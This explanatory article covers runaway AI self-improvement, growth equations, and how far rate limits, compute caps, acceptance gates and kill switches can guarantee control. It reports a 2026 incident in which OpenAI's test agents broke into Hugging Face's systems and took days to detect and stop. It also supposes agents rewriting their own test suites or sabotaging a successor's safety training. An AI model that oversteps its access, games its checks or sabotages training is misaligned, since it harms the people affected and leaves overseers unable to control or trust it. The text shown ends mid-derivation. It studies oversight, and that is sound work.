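# Runaway AI Self-Improvement and What Rate Limits and Kill Switches Can Guarantee

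## Learning rate, rate limit and kill switch defined

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes parts of this loop that already exist: AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write and debug code, propose experiments and analyse results inside the process that builds future models. If each generation of models makes the next one arrive sooner or improve more, events may move too fast for any human to respond. The operator (the people and organisation that run a system and are responsible for stopping it) can try to slow the process with a rate limit or halt it with a kill switch. How much either can achieve depends on what exactly it limits or halts. The term "learning rate" causes confusion here because it has two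 unrelated meanings.

### Origins

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) imagined people keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He was discussing why people dislike the idea of machine thought, not proposing a safety measure. One reason was that a machine might think more intelligently than humans do, and he argued that even if people could keep control by cutting the power, they would feel humbled as a species. He did not say whether the method would work or who would recognise the strategic moments. He thought the danger was remote, but likely to come within the next thousand years if it came at all.

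The argument for runaway improvement came from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

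His argument doesn't fully support the word "unquestionably." The definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the improvement would be large, that the next design would take less time than the last, or that the designers' ability would grow faster than the difficulty of design. Later writers have put those quantities into growth equations, and whether self-improvement runs away depends on their values.

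### Step size and capability growth rate

For a machine-learning engineer, the learning rate is a setting of the training procedure, here called the step size. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The basic method, gradient descent, calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. It then changes the parameter by that slope multiplied by the step size, η, in the direction that lowers the loss.

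A single parameter w is enough to show what happens when η grows. Let the loss be L(w) = ½λw², a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0, where λ is the curvature: the larger it is, the steeper the walls. The slope at w is λw, so one update gives

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

Every update therefore multiplies w by the same number, 1 − ηλ. After t updates the parameter stands at (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value, and it shrinks towards the minimum only if that number lies between −1 and 1, which means η must lie between 0 and 2/λ. With λ = 1 and a start at w = 8:

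| Step size η | Multiplier | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | 40.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves the distance to the minimum. At 2.5, each update overshoots and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. After fifty updates w has passed five billion, and training has diverged. An unbounded step size therefore ruins the learner rather than making it more powerful.

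With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and the steepest direction limits how large η can be. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) states the standard result for quadratic losses like this one: gradient descent converges from every starting point when η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and diverges from almost every starting point when η is above that. For example, if the curvatures are 4 and 1 and η is 0.8, each update multiplies the size of the error in the steep direction by 2.2 and shrinks the error in the gentle direction to a fifth, so gradient descent converges only if it starts with exactly zero error in the steep direction.

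Neural networks do not have quadratic losses, and their training is less regular. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose largest curvature rises during training until it levels off near 2/η. The parameters oscillate in the steepest direction, and because the loss is not exactly quadratic, the oscillation pushes them towards regions of lower curvature. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large networks often cross the quadratic limit without becoming unstable. The limit therefore poorly predicts the exact step size at which a given network fails, but nothing in this work suggests that larger steps bring unlimited ability.

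The step size also affects which examples a system learns faster, so lowering it does not simply slow learning down. Kwag and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and split the run in two when the curvature reached the limit, halving the step size in one branch. After they corrected for the smaller steps, the halved branch learned typical images and those near the border between the classes faster than the other branch, but learned unusual and mislabelled images more slowly.

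The other sense of "learning rate", and the one that matters for runaway improvement, is the capability growth rate, which is how fast a system's measured ability increases. To measure ability, Burtsev fixes a panel of tasks and a standard of performance, then finds the lowest cost at which current AI can do each task to that standard. Capability is the logarithm of the factor by which each cost has fallen since a reference date, averaged over the panel with fixed weights. If costs halve on every task, capability rises by ln 2, about 0.69. If that takes a year, the growth rate is 0.69 a year; if the next halving takes six months, the growth rate has doubled. Burtsev presents the scale as a local coordinate for research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence, and a different panel would give different numbers.

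The step size is a setting for a single training run, and engineers already keep it in the range where training works. The capability growth rate describes progress across successive systems and depends on computing power, research ideas, data and labour. A regulator who capped the step size would therefore not limit the capability growth rate.

### A loop that can include people

A laboratory might use AI agents to write training code for their successor, while human engineers choose the research goals, review some of the agents' changes and decide when to start a training run. The successor then takes over the agents' work and writes code for the model after it. No single program rewrites itself, but the laboratory as a whole improves its own ability to develop AI. Burtsev therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its models, computers,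 evaluation procedures and any remaining human researchers.

In Burtsev's model, the strength of the loop depends on how much of the potential gain from better agents reaches a working successor, so the presence of people does not determine it. A laboratory with many human reviewers can transmit most of the gain if they assess and integrate the agents' work efficiently, while one with no reviewers can transmit very little if most of what its agents write fails its tests. The speed of progress is not evidence of either a runaway or safety. A laboratory could progress faster by buying more computers without strengthening the loop, and a loop that amplifies its own gains could at first do so too slowly for anyone to notice.

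*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a human "in" the loop, who reviews each change, from a human "on" the loop, who audits results and controls deployment while an automatic signal judges individual changes. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system may also alter the test. The laboratory's agents do the bounded kind as long as engineers control the test suite. Once the agents may rewrite the suite, a rising score no longer shows that the successor is better. Nearly all the surveyed papers concern bounded refinement, though the survey can only cover what laboratories publish.

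### The controls

The same laboratory can adopt several controls, and public argument often treats them as interchangeable. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Control | Definition | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Bounds how fast something may change or be used, without stopping it | At most 50 agent-written changes enter the training code each day |
| Compute cap | A rate limit on the computing power available to a system or research programme | The agents' experiments may occupy at most 2,000 chips at once |
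| Acceptance gate | A check that every proposed change must pass before it takes effect | No change enters the training code until it passes a fixed set of tests and a review |
| Pause | A deliberate halt that keeps the system intact for a later restart | The laboratory suspends all training for two weeks while engineers investigate |
| Kill switch | Any mechanism for halting a system quickly | A duty engineer revokes every agent's access, or cuts power to the building |

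Suppose one agent submits a change that subtly damages the successor's safety training. Neither the daily limit nor the compute cap would identify it. If the change is among the day's 50, it goes in, and the daily limit helps only by giving reviewers fewer changes to search. The successor can also keep improving on the same 2,000 chips despite the compute cap, because the agents' other changes may increase algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computing power yields.

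Only the acceptance gate examines the change itself, and it is only as reliable as the test it uses. Chen and colleagues call a test a "verifier" only if it has a soundness guarantee, as a program that checks formal proofs does. They call a test without that guarantee, such as a second AI model that grades the work, a "judge". A gate also doesn't set a rate limit, so one that takes a second per change can pass 86,400 changes a day.

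A pause and a kill switch both prevent further changes to the code, but neither repairs a damaging change already made or removes stored copies of the model. They differ mainly in time and preparation. The laboratory can schedule a pause, save its work and announce the conditions for resuming, whereas a kill switch has to work during an incident that nobody yet fully understands.

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) describes kill switches as a range of mechanisms at different levels, from hardware and power supply to software and network connections. Each can be narrow or broad. Disconnecting one chip disrupts little, for example, while disconnecting a data centre also stops everyone else's work there. The paper also notes that someone other than the developer may have technical control of a mechanism. If the laboratory rents its data centre, its engineers can revoke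 the agents' accounts, but the landlord controls the circuit breaker. Before anyone orders a stop, somebody must establish where the incident originates, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to confirm that it worked. Those tasks take up part of the response time, the interval between the start of a problem and its confirmed stop. Legislators have begun to write their own definitions of a kill switch, some of which would let officials order the stop.

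### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee consists of assumptions, an outcome that follows from them, and a time by which it follows. The guarantee for the laboratory's rate limit might be that if every agent-written change passes through one queue, and the queue counts correctly, then at most 350 such changes enter the training code in a calendar week. An agent with another route into the code would break the first assumption. The guarantee also limits only the number of changes, not how much each one improves the successor. Good's sentence about the last invention has an assumption (the machine is docile enough) and an outcome (no further invention is necessary), but no time.

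Some guarantees rest on a proof. A proof derives the outcome from the assumptions by logic alone, so no experiment could strengthen it. If the loss is the quadratic bowl above with λ = 1 and η = 0.5, then after seven updates w's distance from the minimum is at most 1 per cent of its starting distance, wherever w starts. But a proof covers only the case it describes, and small departures from that case can matter. The rule that too large a step size makes almost every start diverge assumes the ordinary way of measuring distance. Zaika and Shumaylov prove that for every measure of length that does not come from an inner product, the algebra behind ordinary distance and angle, the rule fails on some quadratic loss. In one of their two-dimensional examples, step sizes between 4/3 and 2 lead to divergence from some regions of starting points and convergence from others, with roughly a third of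 directions converging. The other half of the classical result, convergence below the limit, still holds under these measures.

Measured reliability depends on trials. Suppose the laboratory runs 200 shutdown drills, and every agent stops within a minute in 198 of them. These results support an estimate of about one failure in a hundred for incidents resembling the drills. If no drill included an agent running on a machine missing from the inventory, the results are weak evidence about that case. The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because the agents in next year's incident will be successors of those in the drills.

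A promise depends on someone's future conduct. The laboratory may announce that it will halt training within a day if a test shows a dangerous ability. The promise can state its assumption, outcome and deadline as exactly as a theorem, but the outcome still depends on people who must notice the result, have the authority to act on it, and remain willing to halt when halting is expensive. A contract or a statute can penalize the laboratory for breaking the promise, but neither proves that the laboratory will keep it.

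Most working controls combine a proof, a measurement and a promise. The laboratory might prove that its login software rejects a revoked password, measure how long the revocation takes to reach every machine, and promise that the engineer on duty will order it. If the engineer hesitates for a day, the agents can keep working for that day, even though the proof and the measurement are still correct.

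## When self-improvement accelerates without bound

How far a system can improve during one day's delay depends on whether its progress is slowing, steady or speeding up. A single equation for capability, I, allows all three:

dI/dt = a·Iᵖ

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant a sets the pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly current capability feeds back into further progress. Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, a·Iᵖ⁻¹, which falls as I rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

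### Doubling times and the blow-up date

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 100 days. Each later doubling takes the previous one's time divided by 2ᵖ⁻¹:

| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for five | Infinite on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 days | 141 | 200 | 283 | 400 | 1,124 | never |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 | never |
| 2 | 100 days | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 193.75 | day 200 |

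With p at 0.5, capability eventually passes every level, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p at 1, it grows exponentially. With p at 2, the doubling time shrinks so fast that capability doubles infinitely many times within 200 days.

Integrating the equation gives the date. For any p other than 1,

I(t)¹⁻ᵖ = I(0)¹⁻ᵖ − a(p − 1)t.

When p is above 1, the left side shrinks to zero as I goes to infinity, and the right side reaches zero at

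T = I(0)¹⁻ᵖ / (a(p − 1)).

For p = 2 and a starting capability of 1, the solution is 1/I = 1 − at. Capability reaches 2 when at = ½. If that happens on day 100, a is 0.005 per day, and the solution becomes infinite at T = 1/a, or day 200. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the system by day 200, but it can't be used to predict what would stop the growth or when.

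An exponent only slightly above 1 also leads to blow-up, but much later and with little warning. With p at 1.1, the first five doublings take 100, 93, 87, 81 and 76 days, and the blow-up comes after about four years. Anyone measuring those doubling times with an error of 20 per cent could easily mistake the growth for exponential.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) turns the equation into two conditional results. If capability always grows at least as fast as a·Iᵖ with p above 1, it blows up no later than T. If p is at most 1 and a stays bounded, capability never blows up. The second result is a guarantee only if its assumption holds at every future level of capability, including levels nobody has observed yet.

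Growth can also accelerate for ever while capability stays finite on every date. This happens if dI/dt = a·I·ln I, where the proportional growth rate keeps rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two terms that people often merge. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI systems alone can speed up AI progress while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. "Intelligence explosion" means only that capability reaches infinity in finite time, though an operator could lose control in either case.

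### The exponent depends on the scale

If we report capability in the 200-day example as a score s = 1 − 1/I, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent, the equation dI/dt = a·I² becomes ds/dt = a. The exponent changes from 2 to 0, although the system is the same. The score rises by half a percentage point a day and reaches 100 per cent on day 200.

An unbounded scale can mislead in the opposite direction. One widely used measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. If a system succeeded more than 50% of the time and was equally reliable on tasks of any length, its time horizon would be infinite, even though its speed, running costs and effect on research would all be finite.

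Jafari and colleagues claim that their measured exponent doesn't change under any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual test losses. That can't be true in general, because if the panel has only one task, rescaling its loss rescales capability, and the score above shows how much that can change the exponent. A value of p therefore means little until someone specifies what a unit of I does, such as how much it lowers the cost of a fixed piece of research.

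### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev's logarithmic capability scale tracks the falling cost of fixed tasks. His model follows a small improvement, such as a 0.01 rise in capability (roughly a 1 per cent fall in costs), around the development loop.

Better AI can make research more productive. The recursive gain, G, measures how strong this effect is (Burtsev writes it as a, but the growth equation already uses that letter). If G is 2, the improvement could raise research productivity by 2 per cent. Only a share of that gain reaches a successor system, and Burtsev calls this share operational closure, χ. If χ is one half, a gain of 1 per cent reaches the successor.

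Meanwhile the research frontier hardens. The laboratory has used up an easy discovery, and the next one takes more work. If the hardening rate σ is 0.8, the same improvement lowers research productivity by 0.8 per cent. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two effects:

R = χG/σ = (0.5 × 2)/0.8 = 1.25.

The name comes from a close analogy with epidemiology. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead shrinks because the laboratory reaches harder problems sooner, but while it lasts it also makes the researchers more productive, which creates new leads. R is the amount of new lead that one unit of old lead produces before it disappears. If χG and σ are constant and the loop has no delay, the model reduces to the growth equation, with I as the factor by which costs have fallen and p = 1 + χG − σ. In the example p is 1.2, and in general p exceeds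 1 exactly when R does.

The ratio R does not measure the speed of progress. A laboratory that multiplies its spending and staff progresses faster, but in the model it also reaches harder problems sooner, so R does not change. Progress can therefore be very fast even when R is 0.5, but it stops accelerating as soon as spending stops growing.

R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing. Suppose leads erode at a rate of 0.5 a year and an improvement takes six months to return through a successor. With R at 1.05, Burtsev's equations imply that a small lead takes about 35 years to double. With R at 2 it takes about two years. (However large R becomes, the length of the development cycle limits how fast leads can grow.)

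To show how an episode ends, Burtsev places the current research paradigm's frontier at x = 1 and sets σ = 2/(1 − x), so hardening grows without limit as capability approaches the frontier. He also lets the surviving share χ rise from one half towards 1 as AI takes over more of the pipeline. With a gain of 3, R starts at 0.75, climbs to about 1.06 at x = 0.2, then falls to 1 at x = 0.3 and 0.75 at x = 0.5. Self-amplification, which requires R above 1, lasts for less than a quarter of the distance to the frontier, but the capability gained in that stretch remains and brings later milestones forward.

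Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5, and superintelligence at x = 0.8. He sets the pace so that AGI takes 24 years without feedback:

| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
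| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrative, and Burtsev says that no direct estimates yet constrain the gain, the surviving share or the hardening. In the table, feedback changes the second interval far more than the first. Even the weakest feedback, with R never near 1, shortens the second interval by almost 20 years. A new architecture could also push the frontier outwards and start another episode after the first had ended.

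### The argument for a runaway, premise by premise

The case for runaway growth requires four things to be true at once: AI raises research output, the gain feeds back into better AI, returns to research do not fall faster than the gain grows, and no essential input runs short.

**AI raises research output.** The evidence is strongest for programming. According to an essay that Chen and colleagues discuss, by May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was crediting its model Claude with over 80 per cent of the code the company merged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

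Agents can produce merged code without making discoveries, though. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested something close to this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had already made the training 33 times faster when METR gave the task to six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend, and that the models added little. The counterargument is that newer models can find harder improvements. In comparisons by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50 per cent of the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Even so, the UK AI Security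 Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue.

**The gain feeds back.** An agent may improve one part of model-building and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose training needs two processes that each take 50 units of resources, and AI cuts one to a tenth of that. The total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold cut brings it only to 50.5, and no further cut to that process can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which the loop accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI cannot improve.

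A related worry is that AI gets better at tasks a computer can check, such as speeding up code, without getting better at choosing research directions. Chen and colleagues find this pattern in published work, where systems that train on their own output improve in mathematics and programming but deteriorate where answers are hard to verify. Defenders of the premise can answer that an agent that only optimises benchmarks might still stumble on a more efficient way of learning, which would help it in every area, including choosing research directions.

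**Returns do not fall faster than the gain grows.** Good's argument left this premise open. Cunningham and colleagues note that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress has needed more and more researchers. In their terms, a 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas has raised the rate of discovery by well under 1 per cent.

But the products of farms and chip factories could not do the research themselves, however much they improved. With AI, past discoveries can also lead to new ones by producing better researchers. If a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the discovery rate by 0.4 per cent, growth slows. If the same rise also yields more capable AI researchers who add another 0.7 per cent, the total is 1.1 per cent and growth accelerates. The exponent p is this total, 1.1 in the example, measured on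 algorithmic efficiency at a particular moment. The dispute is about how much the more capable AI researchers add, and history before 2025 provides very little evidence on that.

**No essential input runs short.** Besides ideas, research needs data, electricity, money and chips for experiments. Some algorithmic improvements help only at large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues construct, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further adds nothing. It is unsettled how far extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Local opposition can also limit the supply of computing power: at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026.

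The standard reply is that revenue from capable AI buys more of whatever is scarce. This economic loop can sustain acceleration even when algorithmic improvement alone cannot, but building factories and power stations takes time.

Physics sets a final ceiling. Jafari and colleagues include Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, it allows a one-gigawatt data centre to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. A bound like this rules out infinite capability but offers little protection, because a runaway could become dangerous before reaching it. In the 200-day example, capability would reach a ceiling of ten times its starting level on day 180, and a ceiling of a thousand times that level on day 199.8.

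### What the measurements support

The longest record of AI progress uses time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. After changing its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so some of the drop came from the new tasks.

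Doubling times would fall from seven months to three if p were above 1, but also if a better training method moved progress to a faster, steady exponential pace. Telling these apart would require holding the inputs constant, and training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that values above 16 hours, the range that matters most here, are unreliable with its current tasks. A later analysis by METR (2026) suggests that errors in the estimated task lengths alone could be inflating the leading models' horizons, with a plausible correction of about 30 per cent and a possible range from zero to 60 per cent. These horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, and METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

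More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. There was some reason to be cautious about this judgement, because METR (2026) had found the reasoning on automated research in Anthropic's February report inadequate. The February report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

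METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that capability on easily measured tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times since October 2025. It adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

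If the causes simply add up and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase in pace to 1.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI. The effect is large, but the public cannot check it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before its planned stock-market flotation and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful.

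Even if the estimate is right, it shows that the loop exists but not that R is above 1. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the doubled pace of progress understates AI's effect. Because AI adds neither chips nor data, research work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. A larger speed-up suggests that AI is helping research more, but if that much is needed to double the pace, diminishing returns are absorbing more of it, which counts against a runaway.

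Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and the effect of capability on research productivity. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They take the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. A 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent on their exponential version of the index. The product therefore exceeds 1 if one more index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

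The actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. Leading models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On this calculation, the loop is strengthening but does not yet sustain itself.

The margin is smaller than it looks. One estimate listed in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, below the observed 9. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably rising. On the other hand, the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent a point rather than 9. Two of the authors, writing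 for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

One missing number is the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no published figure from any laboratory. OpenAI has said that the fraction of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If spending on agents is already large, research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, so the return to each unit of research is lower and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

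## Why a slow response fails against accelerating growth

An operator must decide how quickly it needs to be able to respond, even if it cannot tell whether growth is exponential or accelerating towards a blow-up. During a response of fixed length, exponential growth adds the same percentage whenever the response starts. If growth is accelerating, the percentage is larger the later the response starts, and even a fast response will finish too late if it starts close enough to the blow-up date.

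### The parts of a response

Response time starts with the problem itself, before anyone knows about it, and has five parts, which can overlap:

| Part | Ends when | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or a monitoring program raises an alarm | Which signals the operator watches, how often, and how large a change must be to stand out from noise |
| Diagnosis | Responders know which system is responsible and what it is doing | The volume of records, and whether earlier warnings reach the investigators |
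| Decision | Someone with authority orders a stop | Who holds that authority, what a needless stop would cost, and what happens if nobody decides |
| Execution | The system stops | How many copies are running, who controls the machines, and whether the tools for stopping them are ready |
| Verification | The operator confirms that no copy is still running | How complete the inventory of copies is |

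An incident in July 2026 gives a realistic duration. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not improving themselves or building a successor, and the incident doesn't show how fast capability grows, so this section uses only its dates.

OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also dates the start of the attack to 11 July, and adds that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside the company's own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test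 runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face and blocked all new runs of the test. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the dates of 19 and 20 July come from OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI took more than eight of the nine days from 11 to 20 July to detect the attack. The first stops came within six hours of the alarm, before the diagnosis was complete. Hugging Face detected the attack days before OpenAI did, though the exact day is unclear. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and analysed it largely with AI. A Wall Street Journal report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face would have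 detected it on Saturday, which fits poorly with "earlier this week".

The nine-day figure also depends on where the count starts. One team at OpenAI noticed warning signs in late May, but according to OpenAI their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Counting from that alert, which shows that detection had worked, OpenAI took 23 days to diagnose the problem and decide how to respond.

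Verification took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family behind most of the attack had been shut down. They then found another saved version of a model from that family and shut it down on 29 July, 18 days after the attack began.

Once an operator has detected a problem, the rest of the response can be quick. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July while it was testing an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. That hour does not include the time between the start of the activity and its detection.

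### What nine days cost

If capability doubles every 100 days, it grows by about 6 per cent (a factor of 2^(9/100)) during a nine-day response, no matter when the response begins.

In the p = 2 example, where capability starts at 1 and the equation blows up on day 200, capability with s days left is 200/s. A nine-day response therefore multiplies it by s/(s − 9), which depends heavily on s:

| Response begins | Capability then | Capability nine days later | Increase |
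|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| Day 100 | 2 | 2.2 | 10% |
| Day 150 | 4 | 4.9 | 22% |
| Day 175 | 8 | 12.5 | 56% |
| Day 187.5 | 16 | 57 | 257% |
| Day 190 | 20 | 200 | 900% |
| Day 191 | 22 | no finite value | – |

The fifth doubling, from 16 to 32, takes only 6.25 days, so it finishes before a response that began at the same time. A response that begins after day 191, when capability is about 22 times its starting level, ends after the blow-up date. The operator then has no basis for estimating how capable the system will be when it stops.

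Cutting the response time from nine days to one hour makes the response more than 200 times faster but postpones the last safe starting point by less than nine days. A one-day response can begin as late as day 199, when capability is 200, and a one-hour response can begin as late as an hour before the blow-up, when capability is 4,800. Each halving of the response time allows one more doubling of capability before the response must begin, but those doublings take very little time.

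The response time also determines the capability level at which the operator should act. Suppose the aim is to stop the system before capability passes 10. If growth is exponential, a nine-day response has to begin by the time capability reaches 9.4. If p is 2, it has to begin by 6.9. If the operator assumes exponential growth and waits for 9.4, but p is actually 2, capability will reach about 16 before the system stops.

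### Measurement and review add to the delay

All of this assumes that somebody knows the system's current capability. Suppose instead that the laboratory tests its system every 90 days. On day 90, a system with a steady 100-day doubling time scores 1.87 and the accelerating system scores slightly lower, at 1.82, because both start at 1 and reach 2 on day 100. The difference becomes clear only at the next test, on day 180, when the steady system scores 3.5 and the accelerating one scores 10. Twenty days then remain before the blow-up, so a nine-day response that waits for the result ends too late if scoring the test and checking the result take more than 11 days.

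A test with a ceiling can hide even that difference. If the highest score it can measure is 3, the result on day 180 is "at least 3" for both systems. The accelerating system reached that ceiling on day 133, so its score stayed flat while it was growing fastest. METR's time-horizon tests have such a ceiling, since they become unreliable above 16 hours.

The start of self-amplification is especially hard to measure because R can pass 1 while progress still looks like ordinary acceleration. To detect it, Burtsev calls for estimating the recursive gain and the hardening rate over successive development cycles. If a cycle lasts six months, collecting data from just two cycles takes a year.

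Diagnosis has a similar problem, because agents produce records faster than people can read them. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them would take almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 people reading eight hours a day for five days. That excludes the much longer transcripts of what each agent did. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine. They "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

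*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) states this limit in general terms. It starts from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The paper turns this into an inequality for human supervisors, in which the range of situations people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from their tools, must at least equal the range of the agents' behaviour at its peak. The inequality is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for counting kinds of behaviour. But the July investigation is consistent with it, since people could review the agents' work only with automated help, and they then had to allow for the automated reviewers' errors too.

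### How much delay a correction can tolerate

An operator could also keep the system running and slow it down whenever it gets ahead of plan. According to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, there is a limit to how late such corrections can arrive and still work.

Let y be the amount by which capability exceeds the planned level, and suppose that any excess grows by itself at a rate r. The operator applies a correction in proportion to the excess, but the correction takes effect only after a delay of τ days:

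dy/dt = r·y(t) − k·y(t − τ).

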